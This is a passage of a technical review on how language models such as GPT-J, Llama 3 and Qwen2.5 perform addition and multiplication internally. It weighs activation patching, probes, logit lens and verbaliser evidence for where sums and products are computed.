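The first-layer MLPs over the operands still had a large effect, just as patching one operand from a donor with the same answer still changed the toy adder's sum. The attention blocks also behaved as if they carried operands, since their effect had the same shape across layers in both experiments, with a peak at layer 13. Only the late MLPs lost most of their effect, and their large effect in the first experiment serves as the positive control.

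The small effect that remained in the late MLPs also shifted, from a peak at layers 19 and 20 when the answers differed to one at layers 14 to 18 when they were equal. GPT-J's mistakes provide further evidence for this split. In equal-answer pairs, patches at layers 19 and 20 were the most likely to correct a wrong answer, while patches at layers 14 to 17 were more likely to make a right answer wrong. Evidently the donor's output at layers 19 and 20 often supplied a usable result, while the output a few layers lower still depended on the particular operands.

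### Tasks without addition

To check whether the late MLPs matter whenever the output is a number, Stolfo and colleagues also tested questions that require a number but no arithmetic. In one template, a person has some quantity of each of two items, and the question is how many of one item the person has. The late MLPs' share was 8.7%, and the largest effect was at the name of the item in question. For factual questions, such as which country a city is the capital of, the share was 4.2%, and the main effect was in early MLPs at the subject, as in causal tracing.

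The tasks also depended on different parts of the MLP output at layer 19. Stolfo and colleagues patched each of its 4,096 dimensions separately and compared the 400 with the largest effects on each task. Sums in numerals and sums in words shared 50% of these dimensions. Sums and number retrieval shared 22% to 23%, and sums and facts shared 9% to 10%, about the overlap expected by chance. These comparisons make it unlikely that the late MLPs merely output numbers of any kind, but they don't rule out a readout used only for the results of calculations.

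### Forming a sum or transforming one

The equal-answer control shows that the MLP output at layers 19 and 20 depends mostly on the result. It does not show whether those MLPs compute the result or transform one that lower layers have already formed. Strictly speaking, an MLP that copied both operands together to its output would also pass the test, as in the toy adder.

Kantamneni and Tegmark addressed this question in the same model, using sums of numbers up to 99. They compared each MLP's total effect on the logits with its direct effect, which they isolated by path patching. MLPs 14 to 18 affected the logits mostly through later components, and their outputs fitted the periodic code for a + b better with each layer. From layer 19 on, more of the effect was direct. The most influential neurons in MLPs 14 to 18 responded mainly to a and b separately, while those in the later MLPs responded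 mainly to a + b.

On this account, the MLPs where the map peaks highest mostly read out the answer, and the addition takes place just below them. The equal-answer results are consistent with this, because an MLP still combining 25 and 7 should react differently to 14 and 18, even though the sum is the same. But the account rests on fitted curves. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the real neuron values with the fitted ones, about 75% of the performance remained. They suspect that the MLPs use identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b, but could not isolate that calculation in the model.

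### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied individual neurons in such MLPs, mainly in Llama 3 8B. Each neuron computes one hidden value and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that value, to the residual stream. The prompts had four tokens, such as "226 − 68 =".

They first used patching to find a circuit, meaning a small set of attention heads and MLPs that accounts for the behaviour. They then replaced everything outside it with average activations and computed its faithfulness:

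F = (NL(circuit) − NL(nothing)) / (NL(whole model) − NL(nothing))

NL is the correct answer's logit divided by the highest logit, and "nothing" means that every component has its average value. The circuit scored 0.96, which isn't the share of questions it answers correctly, because a right answer that narrowly comes second still has an NL of almost 1.

In the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to keep faithfulness high. Nikankin and colleagues found that many of these neurons follow a simple rule. One neuron in layer 24 fires for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of those numbers. They call this a direct heuristic because the neuron itself promotes possible answers. An indirect heuristic responds to one operand, such as one that is even or within a certain range, and often writes information for later layers to use. For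 "226 − 68 =", many heuristic neurons each raise the logit of "158" a little, and together they raise it above the logits of nearby numbers.

An automatic procedure assigned a neuron to a rule if the prompts that activated it most overlapped enough with the prompts the rule predicts. It classified 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation. Two experiments then tested whether the rules mattered:

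- Removing all neurons with one rule lowered accuracy by 29 points on average, from 95%, on prompts that matched the rule. On other prompts the loss was usually smaller.
- Removing neurons from several rules that matched a particular prompt did far more damage than removing the same number of neurons with unrelated rules. In Pythia-6.9B, taking out 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

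Across 50 wrong and 50 right answers, the wrong ones had more matching neurons on average, so the model's mistakes did not come from a shortage of these neurons. However, the neurons raised the correct logit slightly less when the model was wrong. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the model uses neither a general algorithm nor a memorised table of sums. They acknowledge that they defined the rules themselves, so the categories may reflect what people find easy to recognise.

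The removal experiments are good evidence that the neurons help produce the answer, but they don't show where the addition happens. A neuron that fires for results between 150 and 180 may combine the operands itself, or it may read a result that a lower layer has already written. Its pattern of activity across operands would be the same in either case. The direct heuristics in the upper layers could therefore be helping to read out a sum that lower layers computed.

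A follow-up has the same ambiguity. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that three Llama 3 models use many of the same top neurons for bare sums, Python code and word problems. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, they copied the shared neurons' activations at the last token from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions, which shows that the late layers can use these activations in either format. But the successful run had already solved the same problem, so its activations could contain the finished answer.

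### The addition module in Llama 3.1 8B

Feucht and colleagues narrowed the search to the layer-18 MLP in Llama 3.1 8B. As in the toy adder, they could change each input separately by patching just before this MLP, but patching just after it mainly changed the result. To find the neurons responsible, they measured how much of each neuron's output vector lay in the directions that hold the sum, and kept those that scored above 0.4. This left 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP. These included nearly all the neurons that passed the same test for questions about weekdays, months and hours.

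The next table gives the model's accuracy after three interventions. "Only these 28" means setting every other neuron in the layer-18 MLP to zero, and "flipped" means reversing the sign of the 28 activations. For weekdays, months and hours, the figures cover questions that move forward by up to one full cycle.

| Task | Unchanged | Only these 28 | These 28 set to zero | These 28 flipped | Chance |
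|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of numbers from 1 to 100 | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 16.3% | 4.2% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 14.6% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 20.4% | 14.3% |

The neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a less technical account from the interpretability company Goodfire, explains the idea with 6 + 8. The group with period 2 indicates that the sum is even. The group with period 5 adds remainders of 1 and 3 to get 4, and the group with period 10 also gets 4. Each group's outputs add up to a vector that points to the right place on that group's circle, and together the circles indicate 14.

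Llama's MLPs have a feature that suits this calculation. Each neuron multiplies two readings of its input:

activation = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h)

Here h is the incoming state, g and u are learned vectors, and SiLU is a smooth function that mostly suppresses negative values. In questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons have one reading that depends mainly on the starting time and another that depends mainly on the number of hours to add. The trigonometric identity requires this kind of step, multiplying a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. But in plain sums, both readings respond to both operands, so the neurons' role is less clear.

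Two of the neurons deal with whether a sum is odd or even. When Feucht and colleagues set only these two to zero, probability moved from the correct answer to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity. This is stronger evidence for the neurons' function than a general loss of accuracy would be, because the proposed mechanism predicts this specific error.

Patches between tasks suggest that the module produces a number even when the answer is a month. Transferring the sum directions from "six months after August" into a plain addition prompt tends to make the model print "14". The patch produced the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time. It also produced different outputs for 3 and 15, although both stand for March. Even when Llama gave the wrong month, the patch often produced the correct sum, such as 30 for "twenty months after October". In these cases, the model apparently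 added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

Goodfire also points to steering as proof that the model computes with these circles. Feucht and colleagues moved the state to a chosen position on every circle, and on average the answer shifted to the corresponding month. But they had to make the circles ten times their natural size, and the method succeeded on most targets for "seven months after January" while largely failing for "three months after January". The experiment shows that the directions can control the answer, but it is weaker evidence that the model relies on them at their ordinary strength. Goodfire partly concedes this in a footnote, where it calls the story "compelling, but incomplete".

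### Does layer 18 compute the sum?

A component that computes a value must receive the operands and output the result. The layer-18 MLP nearly meets this standard for weekdays, months and hours. Feucht and colleagues could replace each operand with at least 93% accuracy before the MLP, and the answer in 85% to 98% of cases after it. The parity experiment and the patches between tasks support the same conclusion without relying only on that search.

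The evidence is weaker for plain sums. Before the MLP, the search could isolate each operand in fewer than two thirds of pairs, so earlier layers may already have begun to combine them. Probes also detect periodic features of the sum from about layer 15. Without the 28 neurons, the model still answers 24.1% of sums correctly, far above chance, so other components must be able to compute some sums. The model reaches 86.4% accuracy when these are the only neurons left active in the MLP, but that experiment left the other 31 layers intact, so it doesn't rule out contributions from them. Feucht and colleagues think they missed some neurons with long periods, because most of the extra errors involved two large operands.

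Patching the whole state would have placed the addition at a lower layer. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (Yan, 2026) patched the last token's state between three-digit sums in the closely related Llama 3 8B. The model gave the donor's answer in 0% of cases when patched at layers up to 16, and in 100% from layer 17. Feucht and colleagues count layers from 0 rather than from 1 as Yan does, so in their numbering the change comes at layer 16, two layers below the addition module.

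Yan calls this depth the "result-writing boundary", but it may only be where the operands arrive, as in the toy adder. Yan's other experiment is consistent with this, since disabling attention from layer 17 up (in Yan's numbering) reduced accuracy to about zero, while disabling it from layer 18 up had almost no effect. The boundary is therefore the last point where the model needs information from other positions, and the addition can happen later.

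The module makes layer 18 the best-supported site of addition in these experiments, though Llama probably adds elsewhere too. The heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues identified may be part of the same process. Some, such as firing for a particular remainder, resemble the module's periodic groups, and those in higher layers may help turn the sum into a token. Feucht and colleagues examined only one model and did not trace how the sum becomes a token. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute the addition itself to five layers.

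### Heads that carry "add one"

A patch can also produce the donor's number by changing an operation. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave models worked examples in which every sum is one too high, such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", followed by "3+3=". With 16 examples, Gemma 2 9B gave the off-by-one answer (7 for "3+3=") in 86% of cases.

Ye and colleagues used a donor prompt that differed only in having correct sums in its examples, so the model answered 6. They replaced the outputs of six attention heads with those from the donor run. The model then gave the ordinary sum in every case, while replacing six random heads made little difference. This result alone could suggest that the heads carry the number 6.

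To test what the heads contribute, the researchers took the outputs of these six heads and three weaker ones from the off-by-one run and added them to unrelated prompts such as "2=2" followed by "3=". This raised the logit of "4", and other inputs showed the same shift up by one. The heads therefore carry the instruction to add one, and the patch had restored the answer 6 by removing that instruction. Each head supplies only part of it. For example, one promotes the next number and another suppresses the number in the prompt. When the examples were off by two, the heads' effects changed to match.

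## Sums of three numbers: is a partial sum stored on the way?

When a model adds three numbers, it may or may not compute a partial sum first. It could get 77 from "42 + 20 + 15 =" by computing 62 at the second plus sign and storing it there until a later position adds 15. It could also get 77 by keeping each number at its own position and adding all three at the last token.

*States Hidden in Hidden States* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a model given "13 + 24 + 41 =" forms the partial sum 37 at the second plus sign, stores it, and uses it in the next step. The main evidence comes from probes on Qwen-72B that pick the running total out of ten possible values. In the later layers, the probes reached 100% accuracy at the second plus sign, but only 62% at the fifth and 37% at the final equals sign. Probes may also be able to read a total that the model does not use. When the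 prompt told the model to ignore the formula and answer "apple", the probes' best accuracy in the first ten layers stayed the same, although it fell in later layers.

To test whether the model uses running totals, Chen and colleagues blocked all later tokens from attending to the first number, but let them attend to the plus sign right after it. Qwen-72B still got some sums right, though far fewer than before. But the model has processed only one number by the first plus sign, so that position can relay that number but can't hold a partial sum. Their results for a + b + c + d also fit a running total poorly. Probe accuracy for b + c + d peaked before accuracy for the full sum, and they interpret b + c + d as an intermediate step, which would be unnecessary if the model had kept a + b from earlier.

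### Averaging out the other numbers

In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion. They removed connections from Llama-3-8B until the earlier tokens could no longer hold a partial sum, and the model still answered correctly. Their operands run from 0 to 100 and their answers from 0 to 999, so every number is a single token. The last token of the three-number prompts is a space after the equals sign.

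The first step is context-aware mean ablation (CAMA). It replaces the state at each position with an average over many prompts that have the same token there:

h̃_t(L) = average of h_t(L; x′) over prompts x′ with x′_t = x_t

Here h_t(L; x′) is the residual vector at position t after the first L layers, when the model processes prompt x′. Each x′ has the same operators as the original prompt but different numbers.

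In "42 + 20 + 15 =", the software replaces the state at "20" with its average over prompts such as "3 + 20 + 61 =" and "77 + 20 + 8 =". The average keeps the number 20 and its position as the second term of a sum, but nothing specific to 42. At the second plus sign, the software averages over both earlier numbers, and at the last token it averages over all three.

The effect of averaging on a partial sum depends on how the model encodes the sum. Suppose the state at "20" contains the partial sum 62 in a linear code. Averaging the state over first operands from 0 to 100 then gives 50 + 20 = 70, whatever the actual first operand is. In a periodic code with cycles of up to 100, the points on each circle nearly cancel out, so the average contains almost no trace of any number.

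### Letting only the last token read

CAMA covers the layers from the bottom of the network up to a chosen depth. Above that depth, Mamidanna and colleagues use attention-based peeking (ABP), which limits the positions each token can read. If K_t is the set of positions that token t may read, then

score(t, k) = −∞ for every k outside K_t

The softmax turns an attention score of −∞ into a weight of zero. For a few layers, the last token can attend to every position, while all other tokens can attend only to themselves and the first token of the prompt. After that, the last token can also attend only to itself and the first token, so the rest of the calculation has to happen at the last position.

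The first token is a special marker for the beginning of the text, and removing attention to it ruins the model's performance. Attention weights must add up to 1, so heads that have nothing useful to read tend to put most of their weight on this token. Suppose a head gives 0.95 to the marker and 0.05 to its own position. Without the marker, its own position gets a weight of 1, and the head reads the value there at twenty times the usual strength. Attention to the marker carries no information about the sum, because the marker comes before all the numbers and its state is the same in every prompt.

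### Two layers of transfer

Mamidanna and colleagues take the questions that the intact model answers correctly and measure faithfulness as the share that the reduced model also answers correctly. This is stricter than the logit-based measure that Nikankin and colleagues used.

Layer numbers start at 0. On A + B + C, faithfulness stayed high when CAMA covered layers 0 to 14 and collapsed when it also covered layer 15. Preventing the earlier tokens from reading each other in the remaining layers did not reduce faithfulness further. The last token needed to read the other positions only in layers 15 and 16. One passage in the paper gives the number of averaged layers as 14, but the experiments use 15. Those 15 layers, the two transfer layers and the 15 layers of computation at the last token alone add up to the model's 32.

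They call the result the All-for-One subgraph. Its timing fits the results for two-number sums, both Yan's cut-off and the layer-18 addition module.

The table gives the intact models' accuracy and the faithfulness of the same subgraph in two versions of Llama.

| Task | Llama-3-8B, accuracy | Llama-3-8B, faithfulness | Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B, faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + B + C | 0.994 | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
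| A + B − C | 0.932 | 0.944 | 0.956 | 0.974 |
| A − B + C | 0.296 | 0.312 | 0.977 | 0.967 |
| A − B − C | 0.748 | 0.995 | 0.956 | 0.983 |
| A + B | 0.962 | 0.854 | 0.953 | 0.771 |
| A − B | 0.899 | 0.987 | 0.518 | 0.889 |
| A × B | 0.937 | 0.710 | 0.737 | 0.503 |
| A ÷ B | 0.966 | 0.887 | 0.814 | 0.779 |

The subgraph does worse on sums of two numbers than on sums of three, probably because of the prompt format. With the prompt "The sum of A and B is", faithfulness in Llama-3-8B rose from 0.854 to 1.000. Multiplication is a clearer weakness. In Llama-3.1-8B, the intact and reduced models are both right on only about 37% of all products (0.737 × 0.503).

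In Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, the transfer has to start earlier and last longer. Mamidanna and colleagues chose nine averaged layers for both, followed by seven transfer layers in Pythia and eight in GPT-J. Faithfulness for addition was 0.620 in Pythia and 0.647 in GPT-J, on questions the intact models answered with accuracies of 0.584 and 0.559. Faithfulness was highest for multiplication, at 0.780 and 0.794, but the intact models got only 13.1% and 31.6% of products right, and the ones they got right may be the easy ones. Both models are poor at sums of three numbers, so the tests used only two numbers and provide evidence about when operands move, but not about whether a partial sum is stored.

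### What the earlier tokens still do

Mamidanna and colleagues describe the first 15 layers as a waiting period, but the model needs the general context that tokens gather there. The researchers tried four alternatives to CAMA:

- copying each token's original embedding to the end of the waiting period
- averaging over prompts made of random tokens from the whole vocabulary
- letting each token attend only to itself and the first token during the waiting period
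- running each token separately, with only the beginning-of-text marker before it

All four had a faithfulness of zero. Some of them may produce states that the later layers never normally receive. But the last two also remove any information that each number is part of a sum, which CAMA's averages preserve.

The averages can preserve more than the format. Because the operators stay fixed, the averaged state at "20" in "42 − 20 + 15 =" may already encode "subtract 20". CAMA would leave the result of that small calculation intact. The experiment therefore tests only whether earlier tokens need to combine numbers with each other, not whether they need to compute anything at all.

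The subgraph also fails when the model has to work out the calculation from a story or a program. Llama-3-8B solved 99.8% of problems that say how many cookies John and Jane each have and ask how many they have together, but the subgraph's faithfulness was 0.005. Its faithfulness was 0.001 on a short Python program that stores two numbers in variables and prints their sum. These tests kept the 15 averaged layers and two transfer layers, and two layers may have been too few for the transfer. The model may also need to do some of the work at earlier tokens. In the program, for example, it could copy the value of "a" from the line that defines it to the "a" inside the print command, and CAMA would average that value away.

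### Does the intact model store a partial sum?

The All-for-One subgraph shows that Llama-3-8B can add three numbers without a partial sum at an earlier token, but not whether the intact model stores one. Mamidanna and colleagues take the result to suggest that the model doesn't compute A + B early, store it at B and add C later. However, the intact model might store 62 at the second plus sign and also bring 42 and 20 to the last token separately. Removing the stored sum would then leave the answer at 77, just as removing one of two redundant attention heads leaves the output unchanged.

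The strength of this evidence against a stored copy of the partial sum again depends on how the copy is encoded. If the state over "20" held the partial sum in a linear code, CAMA would change it from 62 to 70, and a model that relied on it would tend to answer 85. The subgraph's high faithfulness makes this unlikely. If the code were periodic, however, CAMA would nearly erase the copy, and the model could use the separate operands instead without any visible error.

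Mamidanna and colleagues call the subgraph necessary as well as sufficient. They tested necessity in the intact model by blocking the last token from attending to any other position except the first token, one layer at a time. This greatly reduced performance on every task at layer 15 and affected all but two tasks at layer 16. The model therefore needs attention from the last token to other positions at these layers. But the test can't distinguish the two accounts, because a stored partial sum would also have to reach the last token through attention.

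The intact model depends on a connection that the subgraph can do without. In the same test, blocking the last token's reading at layer 13 harmed the intact model on A − B − C and A − B + C. The subgraph averages out everything specific to the other numbers at that depth, yet its faithfulness on A − B − C is 0.995. One possible reason is that layer 13 brings the last token information about the minus signs, and CAMA preserves that information.

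The attention heads provide better evidence about the intact model. Mamidanna and colleagues started with the 64 heads in layers 15 and 16 and repeatedly removed the one whose loss did the least damage. With only five of these heads left, the otherwise intact model was still 98.8% accurate on A + B + C. Three of the five mainly attend from the last token to the numbers, one head to each. The state over the first number can't contain a sum because of the attention mask, so the head that reads it must be bringing the first number by itself. This head would contribute little if the model relied on a stored total of the first two numbers. Stolfo and colleagues found a similar flow from operands to the last token with two numbers.

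*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) suggests that a model fails on sums and differences of three numbers because the last token doesn't receive every operand it needs. In 62% of samples, at most one operand ever appeared as the logit lens's top token at the last position after an attention block. But the same model could solve two-number problems without both operands appearing, so an operand may be present even when the lens doesn't show it.

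Patching the positions where a partial sum might be stored is a more direct test. On related two-step problems (discussed below), *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) found almost no sign of a separately carried intermediate value.

### Partial sums at the last token

The All-for-One subgraph adds all three numbers at the last token, but it could do so in more than one step. After the transfer, 15 layers remain in which the last token receives no information from other tokens, so the model could compute A + B in one layer and add C in another.

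Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory or Reasoning?*, looked for intermediate results in the intact Qwen2.5-14B. Its tokenizer splits numbers into digits, which rules out the single-token version of CAMA. They took the state at the last token of a prompt such as "3 + (6 − 2) =", patched it into "0 + (0 − 0) =" and recorded the number the model produced. For (a + b) + c, the model began to output a + b when the state was patched at about layer 31 of 48. At higher layers, it output a + b less often and the full sum more often. For (a + b) − c, the rate for a + b barely changed across layers, so this pattern doesn't hold even for all simple expressions.

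As in the toy adder, this kind of whole-state patch can succeed before the model has computed the partial sum. But the logit lens, which skips the later layers, showed the same trends, which makes it more likely that the states contained partial results.

Li and colleagues also used the expression (a − b) + (c − d) to try to show that the model uses these results. The two differences appear mainly at the layer-33 MLP, and the final result appears from layer 36 up. When they replaced the outputs of the 32 heads most important to the layer-33 MLP with outputs from another prompt, the rate at which they could read the differences fell from 47% to 27% for one and from 36% to 21% for the other. The rate for the final result fell from 81% to 26%. Replacing the heads most important to the layer-36 MLP lowered the rate for the final result to 21% but didn't lower the rates for the differences. This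 is expected if the model subtracts first and adds later. But the two most important heads for layer 33 read b and d, which any method of calculating the answer needs, so the drop for the final result doesn't prove that the model uses the differences.

Other intact models also show intermediate values. Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, gave Llama-3.2-3B expressions such as "2 + 3 * 3 =". In 63.6% of 4,401 prompts that the model answered correctly, the intermediate result (here 9) was the logit lens's top token somewhere in layers 16 to 27. It first reached the top after an MLP rather than an attention block, which fits calculation better than copying. A linear probe could also predict the intermediate value straight after layer 0, but this is weaker evidence because, when the value is a sum, the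 probe can add the two operands itself.

A partial sum that can be read from a model's activations may not be a step in the calculation. Polyakov, Hepting and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability Analysis of Arithmetic In-Context Learning in Large Language Models*, gave Pythia-12B a worked example, "a + b + c = d", followed by a new sum. With the logit lens, they found both a + b and b + c, mostly at the equals signs and in later layers. No single order of addition requires both, so at least one must be a by-product unless the model adds in different orders on different prompts.

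## Multiplication in Qwen2.5-7B: four ways of dating the answer

An answer can be readable from a state while the model is still working it out, so different ways of reading states can date the same calculation differently. In 2026, a member of an online forum posted experiments on how Qwen2.5-7B multiplies, and Joshua Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, added patching experiments in the comments. The post and its comments are the main source for the Qwen results below, but they report quick tests with few details. The post asked about "7 multiplied by 24", while Batson used the form "For example, 7x24=168".

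Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers and writes one digit per token, so 168 takes three predictions. The state over "=" predicts the "1", the state over "1" predicts the "6", and the state over "6" predicts the "8". Four methods gave four different impressions of when the model knows these digits:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Trained verbaliser of layer-20 states | Names the digit that Qwen goes on to write in 90.5% of cases |
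| Linear probe | Predicts the digit in 50.8% of cases at layer 20, and is about as confident at layer 5 |
| Logit lens | Has barely begun to favour the digit by layer 24 |
| Patches of the residual stream | Rarely transfer the answer at layer 20, and do so fully by layer 24 |

### A verbaliser that can also multiply

A verbaliser is a language model trained to describe another model's internal states in words. This one is half of a natural language autoencoder, a method that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It works in three steps:

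1. The verbaliser, which starts as a copy of the model under study, receives one residual vector h in place of a token's embedding and writes a description of it.
2. A second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and outputs a vector ĥ.
3. Training adjusts both copies to make the squared distance between h and ĥ small.

Both copies first practise on summaries written by Claude, which keeps the descriptions readable, but the training objective doesn't require them to be true. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

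FVE = 1 − (mean of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (mean of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average state. For the Qwen verbaliser, the developer kitft, in the model card *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, gives a score of 0.752 on the chat and web text used in training.

For 7 × 24, the verbaliser wrote other multiplications: 9 × 12 = 108 before the "1", 2 × 8 = 16 before the "6", and 12 × 14 = 168 before the "8". Each product has the next digit of the answer, 168, in the right place. Across all the problems in the post, the digit matched in 90.5% of cases, against a shuffled baseline of 15%. The products the verbaliser gave were rarely correct for the multiplications it wrote.

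The verbaliser's output does not establish that Qwen has computed the digit by layer 20, because, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn, a verbaliser may infer things that the state does not contain. This one began as a copy of Qwen, and it can process the layer-20 state through another 28 layers for every token it writes. If the state contained only 7 and 24, the verbaliser might multiply them. It may not need to do the whole calculation, because the linear probe had the right digit among its top three guesses in 90% of cases at layer 20. The forum author accepted that the verbaliser was probably doing some of the arithmetic. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence of a similar problem with facts, where verbalisers often report what they learned themselves instead of what the monitored model learned.

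Qwen's mistakes provide a partial check on whether the verbaliser did the calculation itself. Among 137 predictions in which Qwen wrote a wrong digit, the verbalisation hinted at that wrong digit in 88 (64%). It hinted at the correct digit only once, well below the shuffled baseline of about 8%. A verbaliser that solved the problem correctly on its own would have shown the opposite pattern, so the forum author thought it unlikely that the calculation happened inside the verbaliser. That conclusion is too strong, because a copy of Qwen may finish a half-done multiplication with the same mistake. The verbalisation would then still help predict Qwen's output, but it might not show when Qwen itself reached the answer. The count also includes cases where an earlier digit was already wrong, so some of the 137 mistakes may follow from previous ones.

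### Editing the description

The reconstructor can turn an edited description into a patch. When the description listed "6" as an upcoming digit, the forum author changed every 6 in it to a 7, used the reconstructor to convert the new text into a vector, and put it into Qwen at layer 20. These edits produced the intended digit in only about 5% of cases. The forum author also subtracted Qwen's original state from the edited reconstruction and added a large multiple of the difference to the residual stream. This had a meaningful effect in only a minority of cases, and it broke the model's output before it changed the digit as intended.

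These failures have at least two possible explanations. One is that the reconstructor loses the digit. In a separate forum evaluation on competition mathematics, the same Qwen reconstructor distinguished between problems but was almost insensitive to the numbers in them. The other explanation is that layer 20 is too early for even a perfect state to control the digit. Batson's patches support this explanation, because real states barely transferred the answer at that layer either. The 5% figure is therefore weak evidence against the description itself.

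The same distinction arises with words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description of Claude Opus 4.6's state halfway through a rhyming couplet, replacing "rabbit" and related words with "mouse" and its equivalents. When they added the difference between the reconstructions of the edited and unedited descriptions to the state, the rhyme changed about half the time. Replacing the state with the edited reconstruction had no effect. In Claude Haiku 3.5, however, the replacement consistently produced "mouse" when they used a verbaliser trained at the layer where earlier work had located the plan for the rhyme.

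A verbaliser is more useful for suggesting what to test. In one audit, Opus 4.6 answered 491 to an arithmetic problem although a rigged code tool had returned 492. The verbaliser's descriptions suggested the model had already worked out 491 and was reading back its own answer. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each internal feature contributes to an output. The graph showed the model attending to both numbers, but more strongly to its own earlier answer.

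Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained verbalisers for Qwen3-8B that read the states from layers 8 to 35 together. These were better at detecting concepts the researchers had inserted at layer 12. The forum author had wanted access to more than one layer, but a description based on 28 layers would be even harder to use for dating the answer, since it wouldn't show which layer had supplied the digit.

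### Batson's averaged donors

Batson collected Qwen's states over "=" and the digits of the answer for a large table of multiplication problems. He then patched them into other problems, one layer at a time, using three kinds of donor:

- an average of the states from all problems with the same digit in one place of the answer, such as a "6" in the second place
- an average of the states from all problems with the same whole answer, such as 168
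- the states from one arbitrary problem with that answer

Write h(a, b) for the state at one position and layer when the model multiplies a by b. The second kind of donor is then

h̄(c) = average of h(a, b) over all problems with a × b = c

An answer such as 168 has a separate averaged vector at each of the tokens "=", "1" and "6", and each vector goes into the corresponding position in the base run.

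Averaging the states from several problems keeps what the problems have in common and blurs the rest. Suppose the table contains products of a one-digit and a two-digit number. The answer 168 then comes from 2 × 84, 3 × 56, 4 × 42, 6 × 28, 7 × 24 and 8 × 21. No operand appears twice, so the average contains only a faint trace of each. An average over every product ending in 8 mixes far more problems and removes more detail. But an average over products ending in 5 still contains information about the operands, because one of them must also end in 5. And 161 comes only from 7 × 23, so its average is the state from a single problem.

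The toy adder shows why this helps to date a result. After layer 1, the "=" position holds both operands but no sum, yet patching it from "5 + 2" already gives 7. Now average the state there over the eight problems that sum to 7, from 0 + 7 to 7 + 0. Each slot from 0 to 7 in both operand blocks then holds 1/8. A layer-2 neuron for two of these digits computes

max(0, 1/8 + 1/8 − 1) = 0

so no neuron fires and the patch fails. After layer 2, all eight states have a 1 in slot 7 of the sum block. Their average has it too, and the patch gives 7. The averaged donor therefore succeeds only once the sum exists, one layer later than the single donor.

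In Qwen, patching at layer 20 rarely produced the patched-in answer with any of the three kinds of donor. The probability of that answer rose over layers 22 to 24, with some variation between digits and donors, and all three kinds worked fully by layer 24. The success at layer 24 is the positive control for the failure at layer 20.

The single-problem donor is informative here because it keeps the operands and is a state Qwen actually produces. If the positions that predict the answer had received everything they needed by layer 20, the remaining layers should have turned the donor's state into the donor's answer. They seldom did, so layers above 20 probably still use information from the base problem. The averaged donors suggest that the answer is available by layer 24. These results place the last steps of the calculation between layers 20 and 24, but they don't show which attention heads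 or MLPs carry out those steps, or whether Qwen forms a partial product or a rough estimate earlier.

The logit lens gives a later date than patching because it detects the answer only once the state resembles the model's output directions. A patch lets the model's remaining layers read the state, whatever form the answer has. As Batson pointed out, the answer may be complete at layer 24 in a form that the final output layer can't read directly.

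### When an average can work too early

An averaged donor can also succeed before the result exists. Suppose a state represents two numbers in a linear code, a·u + b·v, where u and v are fixed directions, and a later layer adds the numbers. Averaging over all problems with a + b = c gives

average(a) + average(b) = average(a + b) = c

For example, the operands in single-digit sums equal to 12 each average 6. A later layer that adds the two averages gets 12, even though none of the donor states contained a sum. A successful averaged patch would then show only that the operands had reached the patched position. The toy adder avoids this problem because it gives every digit a separate slot and its neurons respond to particular pairs of digits.

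Multiplication is less exposed to this problem. In the six problems that give 168, the operands average 5 and 42.5, and the product of those averages is 212.5. But the problem returns if the model represents logarithms, since log a + log b = log c whenever a × b = c. This is plausible because Zhu and colleagues could read the approximate logarithms of operands from models' states in addition problems. Approximate logarithms could supply the first digit of a product but are unlikely to supply the last. An average over all products ending in 8 should be safer in this respect, because those products vary widely in size.

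### The first layer at which a probe can read the answer

Batson did not believe that Qwen had done the multiplication by layer 5, where the probe was already about as confident as at layer 20. He suspected that attention had brought over enough information about the problem for the probe to guess the answer, so he preferred patches, which test whether the model itself can use the information in its activations.

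He cited Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), who show in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* that models encode properties that don't help with their task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense so that tense could not help. A probe could still read tense from one network's states with 81.0% accuracy, compared with 81.1% after training on mixed tenses. Much of this information came from the pretrained word embeddings. When they started a network of the same type from random embeddings, the probe's accuracy on a related test fell from 78.3% to 62.9%.

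The digits of an answer aren't always readable so early. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) reports that when Qwen3-4B adds, probes for the digits stay close to chance through the early and middle layers, then improve suddenly at layer 24. The type of probe also matters. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), a linear probe failed to predict the first digit of Gemma 2B's answers at any layer, while a circular probe, a logistic probe and a small neural network all succeeded. If one kind of probe fails, that is therefore poor evidence that the model hasn't yet formed the digit.

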